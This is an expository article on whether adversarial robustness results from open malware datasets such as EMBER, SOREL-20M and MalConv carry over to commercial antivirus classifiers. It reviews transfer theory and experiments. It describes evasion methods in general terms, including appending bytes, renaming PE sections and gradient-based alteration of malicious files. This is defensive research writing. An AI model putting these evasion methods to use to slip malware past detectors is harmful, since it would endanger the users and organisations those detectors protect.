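# Do robustness results from open research data hold for commercial security classifiers?

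## Open and production classifiers, and what a robustness result claims

Antivirus software decides whether a file is malicious. For a long time it relied mainly on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware and tend to miss anything new. Vendors therefore added classifiers, statistical models that learn from large collections of labelled files and can then score any file, including new ones. Malware authors respond by altering their files until the score drops. Researchers have spent years measuring how well classifiers withstand these changes, but they can seldom see inside commercial products, so they often test models built on public data instead.

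An open model here is a classifier whose training data or features, and usually its code, are public. A production model is one that a company runs in a product without disclosing its training data, features or thresholds. A robustness result is a claim, based on measurement, about how a classifier's errors change when someone deliberately alters the inputs or when the inputs drift over time. Companies don't use research benchmarks to protect themselves, so a robustness result for an open model matters mainly for what it might imply about production models. How much it implies depends on how the two models differ and on the exact claim.

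### One file through an open classifier

EMBER is the usual open model for Windows malware. Anderson and Roth (2018) released it with features and labels for 1.1 million Windows programs and the code to compute the features. The training set has 300,000 malicious files, 300,000 harmless files and 300,000 unlabeled files. The test set has 100,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless files, all from the last two months of 2017 and later than the training files. Anderson and Roth did not release the programs themselves, because the harmless ones are under copyright and distributing live malware is risky. They labeled the files using VirusTotal, a service that scans a submitted file with about 70 antivirus engines and reports each engine's verdict. They counted a file as harmless if no engine flagged it and as malicious if more than 40 did. This excludes every file on which the engines disagreed much,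 and Anderson and Roth concede that the dataset is relatively easy.

For example, their paper includes the record of one such file, a small console program of 33,334 bytes. Like any Windows program, it is a Portable Executable (PE) file, which has headers with the information Windows needs to load it, followed by sections of code, data and resources such as icons. First, a software library called LIEF parses the headers. It reports a timestamp from April 2013, 41 imported functions (routines the program uses from Windows libraries), no exported functions, no digital signature, and a code section of 3,584 bytes.

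In the next step, feature extraction, Anderson and Roth sort the raw features into eight groups. Five depend on the parser: general file information, headers, imports, exports and sections. The other three need no parsing. The first counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. The second pairs byte values with the entropy of the stretch of file around them. Entropy is a measure of disorder, and it is high in compressed or encrypted content. The third holds statistics on readable text, such as how many strings look like web addresses or file paths.

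The model takes a fixed-length list of numbers as input, but a file can import any number of functions. The code therefore hashes the imports, using a formula to assign each function name to one of 1,024 slots and each library name to one of 256. Two unrelated functions can land in the same slot, and the model then cannot tell them apart. Imports fill 1,280 of the 2,351 numbers in this first version of the feature vector. Version 2 added the data directories, a table of pointers to parts of the file, and has 2,381 numbers. Version 3, from 2025, has 2,568.

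The feature pipeline, the code that turns a raw file into these numbers, is as much a part of the classifier as the model is. Endgame, which originally published EMBER, joined Elastic in 2019, and in the notes to EMBER's code Elastic warns that a model trained on features from one version of the LIEF parser gives unpredictable results on features from another. The list of features is the same in both cases.

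The model consists of boosted decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests on single numbers in the vector (is the file larger than so many bytes? is this import slot empty?), and each path through the tests ends in a leaf with a small positive or negative value. Boosting builds the trees one after another, fitting each to the errors that the earlier ones left. EMBER's benchmark has 100 trees of up to 31 leaves. To score a file x, the software finds the leaf that x reaches in every tree, adds up the values and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

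score(x) = σ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₁₀₀(x)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

### The threshold, and why the false-positive rate comes first

To turn scores into verdicts, someone chooses a threshold τ and flags every file that scores at or above it. The detection rate is the share of malicious files flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless files flagged. Lowering τ can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. Anderson and Roth found that, with τ at 0.871, their model flagged fewer than 0.1% of the harmless test files and about 93% of the malicious ones. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught over 98% of the malicious files.

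A detection rate means little without a false-positive rate. Anderson and Roth also ran the Adobe Malware Classifier, a free tool from 2012 that uses seven features from a file's headers, on their test set. It detected 92% of the malware, about the same as EMBER's benchmark at its strict setting, but it also flagged 53% of the harmless files. On 100,000 harmless files, that is about 53,000 false alarms, compared with fewer than 100 for the benchmark at that setting.

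Robustness comparisons also depend on the detection threshold. Suppose an attacker's changes lower a file's score from 0.95 to 0.90. The same model still catches the altered file at a threshold of 0.871 but misses it at 0.93. At the extreme, a detector that flags every file is impossible to evade. Two detectors must therefore be set to the same false-positive rate, on the same harmless files, before their robustness can be meaningfully compared.

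Setting a threshold for a low false-positive rate takes a lot of data. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) note in *EMBER2024* that many detection tasks call for rates below 0.1%. In EMBER's test set, the threshold depends on 100 harmless files at 0.1% and only ten at 0.01%, where a few unusual files could move the threshold. This is why *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) used the two largest collections then available, one of which had over 2.8 million harmless test files.

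### Other open datasets, and a model that starts from bytes

That larger collection, SOREL-20M, covers nearly 20 million Windows files that the security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs gathered between January 2017 and April 2019 (Harang and Rudd, *SOREL-20M*, 2020). It uses the features of EMBER version 2. The labels come from Sophos's labelling process, which merges external and internal sources (Sophos AI, *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset*, 2020). Unlike EMBER, the release includes the malware itself, about 9.9 million files, with two header fields set to zero so that the programs will not run.

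EMBER has had two more editions. The 2018 edition used version 2 features, and its makers picked files to be harder for a model to classify. Joyce and colleagues assembled EMBER2024, with 3.2 million files first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. It covers three kinds of Windows program, Android apps, Linux programs and PDF documents. A file counts as malicious if at least five unrelated engines flag it, and as harmless if none does on a rescan at least 30 days after the file first appeared. A separate set holds malware that every engine missed at first. On the ordinary test set, whose files are up to twelve weeks newer than the training files, the benchmark model detects 94.48% of malware at a 1% false-positive rate.

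That figure can't be compared directly with the 98% of the first EMBER, because the files are newer, the formats are more varied, and a rule of five engines admits many borderline cases that a rule of more than 40 excluded. Joyce, Miller and colleagues have posted the fourteen trained models in *EMBER2024 Classifiers*. Anyone can download them and test an altered file against them as often as they like, but no production model offers that much access.

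Another open model, MalConv, appears constantly in this literature. Raff, Barker and colleagues introduced it in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (2017) as a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes instead of hand-made features. It takes up to two megabytes of input; *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) explains that the software pads shorter files and cuts off the rest of longer ones. MalConv first turns each byte into a short list of learned numbers, because byte value 200 is no closer in meaning to 201 than to 3. Then 128 filters pass over the file in separate windows of 500 bytes. The network keeps only each filter's strongest response, so a telltale pattern counts wherever it appears in the file, and a final layer turns the 128 responses into a verdict.

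When Anderson and Roth trained MalConv on the programs behind EMBER, it detected 92.2% of malware at a 0.1% false-positive rate and 97.3% at 1%, slightly less than the trees at both rates. Researchers have since tried deeper networks and, according to *Bytes to Threats* (2026), transformers.

### What a product adds or changes

The EMBER benchmark is a single model, trained once, and Endgame's *Introducing Ember* distinguished it from the company's production classifier on the day of release. A commercial product contains a classifier among many other components. Elastic is a useful comparison because it hosts EMBER's code and also sells a detector, Elastic Defend.

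Open and production classifiers differ first in their training data. According to *Malicious File*, the documentation for one of Elastic's detection rules, the company trains its models on hundreds of millions of executables and releases updates about once a month. EMBER has 600,000 labelled training files. Harang and Rudd put commercial training sets in general at tens to hundreds of millions of files. Much of this commercial data comes from customers. Elastic says that Elastic Defend's settings let it collect samples of unknown malware from the machines it protects unless the customer turns this off. Joyce and colleagues describe this kind of client telemetry as common among large security companies. Sophos is known to have done its own labelling for at least SOREL-20M.

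Elastic pairs its classifiers with parts that involve no machine learning, such as signatures written in YARA, a pattern language for describing malware. It also ships lists of known file hashes, short fingerprints that each identify one exact file, because machine learning is never perfect, according to Elastic's *Automating security protections rapid response to malware*. A reply in the company forum thread *How often does Elastic Defend integration auto update signatures* says that the model is updated monthly, while exception lists that correct its false positives go out most working days. Customers can add their own entries to a deny list, as Elastic's *Blocklist* explains. Before Elastic Defend raises a malware alert on Windows or macOS, it checks a cloud service by default to see whether the alert is a known false alarm.

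CrowdStrike's *EMBER2024* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in antivirus systems in general. Signatures, lists and cloud lookups handle known files, leaving unknown ones to the classifier.

Other parts watch what a program does once it runs. Elastic updates its behavioural rules twice a month, according to the forum thread. Microsoft says that in its antivirus, suspicious sequences of actions on a customer's machine trigger further analysis by models in the cloud. The company also runs several classifiers at once. Its *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes a first layer of small models on the customer's computer, many specialised by file type, which work with models in the cloud.

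The vendors document all of this themselves. Outsiders have to infer the rest, including some of what matters most for robustness: which features a production model uses, where its threshold lies, how the product weighs one component's verdict against another's, and whether the vendor trains on altered files. SOREL-20M's use of EMBER-like features doesn't show that Sophos's product uses them too, since a company may well choose familiar features for a public dataset because they reveal nothing about its product. The exception lists also make thresholds harder to guess. A vendor that can cancel false alarms within a day could set a lower threshold, and so catch more altered files, than if it relied on the same model alone, but whether any vendor does this is not public.

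### Changing a file without breaking it

Evasion means getting a malicious file past a detector that would otherwise have flagged it. The attacker looks for a functionality-preserving change, one that doesn't affect what the program does, and the PE format allows many. Raff and colleagues point out that almost everything in a PE file can be moved if the pointers to it are corrected. Sections can also be renamed. The code section is named .text by convention, but Windows ignores the name when it loads the program, so renaming the section changes several numbers in EMBER's feature vector without affecting the program's behaviour. Adding data that the program never uses changes the byte counts and the file size, and in MalConv it can raise a filter's strongest response.

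However, many changes to the 2,381 numbers correspond to no working program, or to no program at all. A researcher who alters the vector directly has shown something about the model's mathematics, but still has to produce a file with that vector and check that the file works as malware.

The usual measure is the evasion rate:

evasion rate = (malicious files that score ≥ τ before the change and < τ after it) / (malicious files that score ≥ τ before the change)

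Both lines rightly exclude malware that the detector missed from the start. Both also include the threshold τ, which is one more reason to fix the false-positive rate first. A whole product has no single τ, so "flagged by the product" has to replace it. The resulting number measures the classifier together with the hash lists, the cloud service and everything else in the product.

### Four things that might transfer

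Papers that test an open model and draw conclusions about commercial products tend to use the word "transfer", which can refer to at least four different claims.

In example transfer, the most literal kind, an input altered to fool one model also fools another without further changes. For example, a tester might rename sections of a malicious file and add data until the EMBER model no longer flags it, then scan the altered file with a commercial product that had caught the original. If the product misses it, the example has transferred, but the test doesn't show why. The product may have recognised the original from a list of known hashes, and changing even one byte changes a file's hash. In that case, any alteration would have got the file past the list, and the product's classifier may not share the EMBER model's weakness.

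Attack transfer concerns whether an attack method also works on another model. Suppose a tester's program tries one change to a file after another and keeps whatever lowers the model's score. Run again on a second model, the program might succeed just as often but produce completely different files, so attack transfer can hold where example transfer fails. The opposite can also happen. A product that returns only a yes or a no, or blocks a customer who submits thousands of near-identical files, may not give the program the feedback it needs, yet still let through a file prepared against another model.

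Weakness transfer means that two models share the same kind of flaw, though exploiting it may take different inputs. A likely example comes from Raff and colleagues, who report that models trained on a common sort of public collection, with harmless files from a clean Windows installation, learned to recognise "from Microsoft" instead of "benign". Anderson and Roth report the same suspicion about Adobe's classifier, whose harmless training files were also largely Windows programs. Its 53% false-positive rate fits that suspicion, although they add that stale training data could be the cause. The suspected flaw and its source are the same in both cases. Even so, a small developer's program that one model wrongly flags may not be flagged by the other, because one may use seven header values and the other byte sequences. Testing for a shared weakness therefore takes many files that vary in the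 suspect property, not just the files that one model got wrong.

Ranking transfer means that the model or defence that does better on open data also does better on other data. This is a more modest claim, and perhaps the one benchmark papers rely on most. For example, the trees beat MalConv on EMBER, and the ranking transfers if they also beat it on a vendor's private collection. Harang and Rudd found at Sophos that 3 to 4 million validation files are enough for a stable rank order between models. That finding concerns sampling noise. It doesn't show whether another company's files would give the same order, or whether the order would hold once attackers start altering files.

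A ranking of defences can also hold when their evasion rates change. For example, attackers might evade defence A 20% of the time and defence B 40% of the time on open data, but 60% and 80% of the time on a vendor's data at the same false-positive rate. A would still be the better choice, but using its open-data rate to predict the product's would underestimate evasion by a factor of three. The comparison also would not show whether any altered file had evaded both the open and production versions of either defence.

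## Theory: when two differently trained models should fail alike

Example transfer is the easiest of these claims to express mathematically. When a tester alters a file until the open model's score drops, the same alteration may also lower the production model's score. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) approximates the size of that second drop using the behaviour of both models near the file.

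### The gradient account

We can treat a file as a point whose coordinates are its feature values. If a model's score changes smoothly, it has a gradient at that point. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per feature, each giving the rate at which the score rises as that feature increases. Drawn as an arrow, the gradient points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and a longer arrow means a steeper rise.

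Demontis and colleagues work with the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. For a malicious file they use minus the malware score, so raising the loss and lowering the score are the same thing. An attacker who can see only a surrogate, and who may move the file a distance ε, does best to move it straight along the gradient of the surrogate's loss. If ∇ℓ̂ is that gradient and ‖∇ℓ̂‖ its length, the change to the file is

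δ = ε × ∇ℓ̂ / ‖∇ℓ̂‖

Over a short step, the target's loss is close to a straight line. To find its increase, multiply the change in each feature by the target's own gradient for that feature, and add up the results:

Δℓ ≈ δ · ∇ℓ = ε × ‖∇ℓ‖ × cos θ

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the target's loss, and θ is the angle between it and the surrogate's gradient. If the two gradients point the same way, cos θ is 1 and the attacker does as well as someone with full access to the target. At a right angle, cos θ is 0 and the step has no effect on the target, even if it fools the surrogate. Past a right angle, the step raises the target's malicious score for the file.

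The length of the target's gradient limits how much a step of a given size can change the target's loss, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. Penalising a model for large weights during training tends to shorten its gradients and make it harder to evade. The cosine between the two models' gradients, or gradient alignment, determines which of several surrogates works best against a given target. Demontis and colleagues add a factor that isn't in the formula, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point would change if the surrogate were retrained on a fresh sample from the same distribution. If it would change a lot, the attack may rely on a peak in the loss that exists only in that surrogate. The loss of simple surrogates varies less, so attacks prepared on them should transfer better.

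They tested this on handwritten digits and on DREBIN, a public collection of about 120,000 harmless and 5,000 malicious Android apps. For DREBIN, they kept the 5,000 most informative features, set each classifier to flag 0.5% of harmless apps, and let the attack add up to 30 features to each of 1,000 malicious apps. Attacks tended to transfer better when alignment was higher, and simpler surrogates were generally more effective. On the digits, surrogates trained on a fifth of the data did about as well as those trained on all of it.

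The setup favoured transfer, though, because the attacker knew the features, and the surrogate and target were trained on samples from the same collection. An attacker on a production model usually has neither advantage. An outsider also can't compute the cosine without the production model's gradient, so the formula can explain why files did or didn't transfer but can't predict the result for a particular product.

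### A worked example

Suppose that two models each score files with a weighted sum of the same two features. The open model's weights are (2, 1) and the production model's are (0.5, 2). A malicious file scores 1.5 points above each model's threshold. Because the scores are linear, each model's gradient equals its weights and the formula is exact, as *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves for linear models in general.

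The open model's gradient has length √(2² + 1²) = 2.24. A step of length 1 in the opposite direction changes the features by (−0.894, −0.447) and lowers the open score by 2.24. The same step lowers the production score by only 0.5 × 0.894 + 2 × 0.447 = 1.34. The formula gives the same answer, because the production gradient has length 2.06, the cosine between the two gradients is 0.65, and 2.06 × 0.65 = 1.34.

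| Change to the file | Open score, relative to threshold | Production score, relative to threshold |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1.50 | +1.50 |
| Step of 1 against the open model | −0.74 | +0.16 |
| Step of 1 against the production model | +0.04 | −0.56 |
| Step of 1.2 against the open model | −1.18 | −0.11 |

The step of size 1 gets the file past the open model but not past the production model. Any step over 1.12 gets it past both. The smallest step that evades the open model, 0.67, lowers the production score by only 0.90. A tester who stops as soon as the open model's verdict flips will therefore see less transfer than one who keeps going. This is why Demontis and colleagues designed their attacks to produce the most confident wrong answer that the permitted changes allowed.

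If the production model also uses a third feature that the open model lacks, such as the reputation of the website the file came from, and that feature adds 1 point to this file's score, the file is 2.5 points above the production threshold. The tester's step, which is based on the open model, does not change the new feature and still lowers the production score by 1.342 per unit. The tester therefore needs a step of 2.5 / 1.342, or about 1.86. An attacker who knew about the feature, and could change it as freely as the others, would need a step of only 1.09 if its weight were 1. The production model is still easy to evade for someone who can see it, but the open model is now a poor basis for choosing the step.

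### Trees and real files

EMBER's benchmark model is made of decision trees and has no useful gradient. Its score stays flat as a feature changes, then jumps when the feature crosses a cut-off in one of the trees. To change the scores of two such models, an alteration must cross a cut-off in both. Training software often takes cut-offs from values in the training data, so models trained on different data can have different cut-offs.

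How well a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, resists attacks designed for other models depends on how those attacks change the input. Demontis and colleagues found that even small alterations to images of digits, made to fool other models, also fooled forests. One tree tested whether a certain pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised it from 0 to 0.028. The attack changed almost every pixel slightly, so it was likely to cross a threshold on every path through a tree. The attack on Android apps could add only a few features, which left many trees unaffected, and the forests resisted it much better.

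Hsu and colleagues give a rule that doesn't require gradients. If two models disagree on 5% of any set of altered files, their error rates on that set can differ by at most 5 percentage points, because the models disagree whenever one is right and the other is wrong. Two models that seldom disagree on altered files must therefore fail alike. In an experiment with small decision trees of nearly equal accuracy, Hsu and colleagues listed every change that fooled the best tree. The trees that disagreed most with the best tree on ordinary data tended to be fooled least by those changes. However, a tester can apply the rule to a product only after collecting its verdicts on the altered files, and those verdicts are already enough to measure the transfer directly.

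A further complication is that an attacker needs a working program as well as a feature vector that evades the classifier. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of possible feature vectors the feature space and the set of actual objects, such as programs, the problem space. An attacker can set the pixels of an image one by one, but can't convert software features directly back into a program, so has to search for a program that matches the evading vector. The program must still work and be reachable with changes the attacker knows how to make. It should also look plausible to an analyst, and the changes should survive routine clean-up such as the removal of code that never runs.

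Meeting these conditions also changes features the attacker didn't intend to change. Adding one harmless function call, for example, may require valid parameters and extra imports. Pierazzi and colleagues call these unintended changes side-effect features. If η denotes them, the altered file is at x + δ + η instead of x + δ. Suppose that in the worked example, making the step of size 1 in a real file also raises the second feature by 0.2. The open model's score still falls by 2.04, and the file still evades that model. The production model gives the second feature twice the weight, so its score falls by only 0.94. Side effects can also help the attacker, and computing them in advance is generally infeasible.

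Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an evading file can exist only if an evading feature vector exists within the limits on how features may change. The reverse holds if the attacker can turn every permitted feature change into a real file, which is seldom possible with software.

Real files don't necessarily transfer less often, because a change to a file affects every model that scans it. Code copied from a harmless program also changes features that the production model uses and the open model doesn't, and may well make those look harmless too. The third feature in the worked example stayed fixed only by assumption. Pierazzi and colleagues copied slices of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones. With a dataset of 170,000 apps, they evaded both the open DREBIN classifier and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. Their experiment shows that attackers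 can turn changes to feature vectors into real programs, but it didn't test transfer, because the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier.

### Fragile features that models share

The gradient formula takes the angle between two models as given. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, offer a reason why it is often small. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to average zero. With the correct label y written as +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst change δ that the rules permit:

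useful: E[y × f(x)] > 0

robustly useful: E[min over δ of y × f(x + δ)] > 0

Some features help predict the correct label, but an attacker can alter the input so that these features indicate the wrong one. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so models use these fragile features along with robust ones.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that fragile features carry real information using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They changed each picture slightly so that a trained network assigned it to the wrong class (every dog to "cat", for example), then relabelled it with that class. A new network trained only on these pictures classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. To a person, all the training pictures look mislabelled, so the network must have learned from the fragile features. The researchers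 also trained five network designs on data of this kind. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by examples prepared on the original network.

Which features count as fragile depends on the changes an attacker is allowed to make. For images, these are usually too small to see, but for malware they include anything that leaves the program working, so a fragile feature can be quite visible. Pierazzi and colleagues describe an earlier attack on a detector of malicious PDF documents, which revealed that the detector relied heavily on whether a file contained font objects. Fonts don't make a document malicious, but any detector trained on similar documents could have learned to rely on the same feature, and the weakness would then transfer because of the training data.

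Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, computed a change without using any model. They shifted the feature vectors of DREBIN apps along the difference between the average malicious app and the average harmless one, which altered fewer than 10 of 1,000 features on average. Accuracy fell from above 94% to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. The altered vectors may not correspond to working apps, but the result suggests that a dataset can give quite different models the same weakness.

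These arguments assume that the models learn from the same kind of data. Ilyas and colleagues assume independent samples from one distribution. So does *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018), which proves that linear classifiers trained on such samples share directions of attack with high probability. Files from a vendor's customers don't come from the same distribution as files that a public dataset kept because antivirus engines agreed on them. Font objects, for example, might predict malice in one collection and nothing in the other. A 2026 review, *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, also notes that transfer between datasets requires weaknesses common to both. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) bounds an attack's loss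 of effectiveness in terms of the discrepancy between the surrogate and target models, which is unknown for a commercial product. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, fragile features are usually the first to change when someone improves a model, so a product updated monthly may have lost a weakness that a frozen benchmark still has.

Adversarial examples may not transfer at all between models that rely on different features. Tramèr and colleagues point out that if two models use separate subsets of the features, an example made specifically for one won't fool the other. They also showed that transfer can fail when both models receive all the features. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and altered images transferred between them more than 60% of the time. Then they changed two central pixels so that their values had the same sign in every 7 and opposite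 signs in every 3. A quadratic model can rely completely on this pattern, but a linear model can't use it. Both models were accurate, and small changes could still fool each of them. But the changes that fooled one model didn't fool the other.

Fragile features aren't the only proposed cause. Ilyas and colleagues allow for others, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) argues that no explanation is widely accepted. It proposes superposition, in which neural networks represent more features than they have neurons, so the features interfere with one another. The two accounts may be compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) traces this interference to correlations in the input data, which again makes transfer depend on the data. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) found that, on synthetic data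 with known fragile features, training against attacks removed exactly those features.

Adversarial training, or training on altered inputs, also seems to make models more alike. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that adversarially trained classifiers are sensitive to similar changes and are fooled by adversarial examples made for one another, but that these examples transfer poorly outside the group. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) compared 36 network designs and found that examples transfer better when the surrogate was adversarially trained. If the same holds for malware detectors, the best open surrogate for a product depends on whether the vendor trains on altered files.

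In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested which shared features make detectors fail on the same altered images. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets, then tested images altered to fool each detector on all the others. With the first attack method, sharing the exact design mattered most, raising the success rate by about 22 percentage points. With the second, shared pretraining added 21 points and shared training data added 19. The average success rate on another detector was only 7.21% with the first method and 19.52% with the second.

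Besides these averages, Mamede and colleagues measured how often at least one altered version of an image worked. Using only surrogates that had neither the target's design nor its full set of training fakes, they found a success rate of 64.48%. Each image had at least 60 altered versions, so an attacker would need many attempts or some luck. Still, a test with a single open surrogate can miss most of the transfer that a patient attacker would find. However, all five training sets came from one benchmark, and a vendor's data may differ from public data by much more than these sets differ from one another.

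Most of this evidence concerns neural networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) calls transfer from neural networks to classifiers with hand-made features "critically underexplored". EMBER's trees are classifiers of this kind.

### Whether rankings survive new data

Ranking transfer doesn't require two models to fail on the same files, so it could hold where example transfer fails. The best general evidence comes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs that was for years the main benchmark in image recognition. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) reports how existing models performed on newly collected test sets. On one of these, with an answer counted as correct if it was among a model's top five guesses, the 13 leading models all scored 0.5 to 1.0 points lower than on the original test set, but none moved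 by more than one place in the ranking. Many adjacent models differed by 0.2 points or less, so even those moves may be noise.

A vendor trains its own model on its own data rather than only re-testing an open one. Salaudeen and Hardt's work on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative to ImageNet, comes closer to that situation. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), they took six well-known learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot. The algorithms brought similar gains there, and their ranking was stable even though absolute accuracy differed a lot.

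Other studies are less encouraging. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt, 2023) tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six datasets collected for practical purposes, such as sorting pictures from wildlife cameras. On several of these, higher ImageNet accuracy didn't consistently bring better results. *LOVM* (2023) likewise found that ranking vision-language models by their ImageNet scores misses how their order changes from one dataset to the next.

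Rankings also depend on how the data is labelled. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) found that scores on the original and corrected labels were closely related among weaker models, but less so among the strongest. EMBER's labels come from counts of antivirus verdicts, so models may rank highly on it partly because they reproduce those verdicts well. A vendor with its own labelling process could get a different ranking. Large differences between methods seem likely to persist on similar data, but small differences near the top of a table may not.

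However, nobody in these studies chose the new images to hurt a particular model, whereas attackers do that with files. Hsu and colleagues prove that, among linear models with gradients of equal length, a strong enough attack on one model hurts the others more the closer they are to it in angle, however they rank on unaltered data. For example, suppose model A scores a malicious file 1.0 above its threshold and has a cosine of 0.9 with the attacked model, while model B scores it 0.7 above and has a cosine of 0.5. After an attack step of 0.5, A still has the larger margin, at 0.55 to B's 0.45. After a step of 1, B has the larger margin, at 0.20 to A's 0.10.

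The ranking therefore depends on how far attackers go and on which model they use to prepare their files. The top-ranked open model is a natural surrogate, and files prepared on it may also evade any product that resembles it. In a test with files prepared on EMBER's trees, a defence could rank first just because it differs from those trees, and it would lose that advantage once attackers prepared their files on another model.

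## Experiments that change the training data

A vendor could copy an open model's design and still get a different classifier, because it would train on its own files. Researchers can test how much this matters by training one design on several datasets and attacking each copy. *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* did this in 2018 with MalConv, the network that reads raw bytes. Octavian Suciu of the University of Maryland wrote the paper with Scott Coull and Jeffrey Johns of the security company FireEye, so the team could use FireEye's own files as well as public ones.

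### One network, three training sets

Their largest training set, which they describe as production quality, had 12.5 million files from VirusTotal, ReversingLabs and FireEye, 2.2 million of them malicious. The smallest had 4,000 harmless and 4,598 malicious files from the same collection, to match the size of the dataset used in an earlier attack on MalConv. For the third model, they used the pretrained MalConv that came with EMBER.

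For each model, they picked 400 malicious files that it detected and added bytes to the end of each file, where Windows ignores them. One attack copies these bytes from the start of a harmless file. The other, a one-step gradient attack, starts by adding random bytes, which MalConv turns into short lists of numbers. It computes the gradient once, shifts those numbers by a fixed amount in the direction that makes the file look harmless, and replaces each added byte with the one whose list is closest to the result. The table shows the share of files that evaded each model.

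| Attack | Training set | 500 bytes added | 2,000 bytes | 5,000 bytes | 10,000 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless content | Small | 4% | 5% | 6% | 9% |
| Harmless content | EMBER | 0% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmless content | Large | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| One-step gradient | Small | 1% | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| One-step gradient | EMBER | 13% | 18% | 26% | 33% |
| One-step gradient | Large | 13% | 30% | 52% | 71% |

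The small model is the easiest to evade with harmless content but the hardest to evade with the gradient attack, which works best against the large model. With 400 files per model, the gap between 33% and 71% is far too wide to be due to chance, but the difference between 2% and 1% is only four files and may well be.

Suciu and colleagues think the small model overfitted, meaning that it memorised details of its few training files. Byte sequences from particular harmless files could then count strongly in a file's favour, so pasting them into malware sometimes got it past the model. The larger models were trained on too many harmless files to put much weight on any one sequence.

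They explain the gradient attack's results by saying that a model trained on more data learns more about byte sequences, which makes a single gradient more informative. On the small model, one gradient is a poor guide to changing thousands of bytes at once, and they expect that recomputing it after each change would work better. If so, the 1% result reflects the attack's limits more than the model's robustness. The model was a weak detector, with only 73% accuracy on the large test set.

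They couldn't confirm this. They also implemented the earlier paper's attack, which repeatedly updates the added bytes, but none of the resulting files evaded detection. Adding only random bytes never worked either, although the earlier paper had reported success rates of up to 15%.

Adding bytes to a file can change MalConv's verdict because the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. Ten thousand added bytes fill 20 of the network's 500-byte windows, and if those windows produce stronger responses than the original content, the network uses them instead. More training data did not remove this weakness, and the large model was the most vulnerable to it.

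The attack worked on both models when run afresh on each, and both had the same kind of flaw, but files altered to evade one model almost never evaded the other. Suciu and colleagues tested files that had evaded the EMBER model on the large model, and vice versa, using only files whose originals the second model detected. At most 2 out of 400 evaded the second model. The 400 may include files that never evaded the first model, but the reported success rates imply that at least 60 did, so two is still a small share. The gradient account would predict this result if the two models' gradients were nearly at right angles for the added bytes.

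The experiment doesn't quite support the conclusion that open data understates the danger to production models by half. Suciu and colleagues trained the small and large models themselves in the same way, so comparing those two isolates the effect of using more data from one collection. Someone else had trained the EMBER model, so comparing it with the large model changes the training procedure as well as the source and number of files. Suciu and colleagues also don't report setting the models to a common false-positive rate, so part of the gap could come from differences in their thresholds.

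A second attack shows how hard it is to test two models under equal conditions. It rewrites unused gaps between a program's sections, and it succeeded on up to 15% of files against the EMBER model and 28% against the large one. However, it changed an average of 291 bytes per file against the EMBER model and 1,117 against the large one.

The large model was a research network trained on a vendor's data, not a commercial product. It was 89% accurate and had none of the signatures, hash lists or cloud checks that surround a commercial classifier. The transfer test used only one-step attacks, and Suciu and colleagues left stronger ones for later work.

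### Stronger attacks on a second network

*Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) compares copies of another byte-reading network, some trained on EMBER and others on a proprietary production-quality dataset of 16.3 million files. *Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019) had already examined this network under several training regimes. The 2020 paper's attacks recompute the gradient many times, and the most effective ones create new space near the start of a file and fill it with chosen bytes.

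When the attacker had full access to the model, the copies trained on proprietary data were easier to evade than the EMBER copies in almost every test, consistent with the gradient attack on MalConv. They were also more vulnerable to adversarial files prepared on other models, while files prepared on them had little effect on the EMBER copies. Attacks therefore transferred better from the EMBER copies to the proprietary-data copies than the other way around. This matters to someone who tests an open model in place of a product, because attacks would transfer in the same direction.

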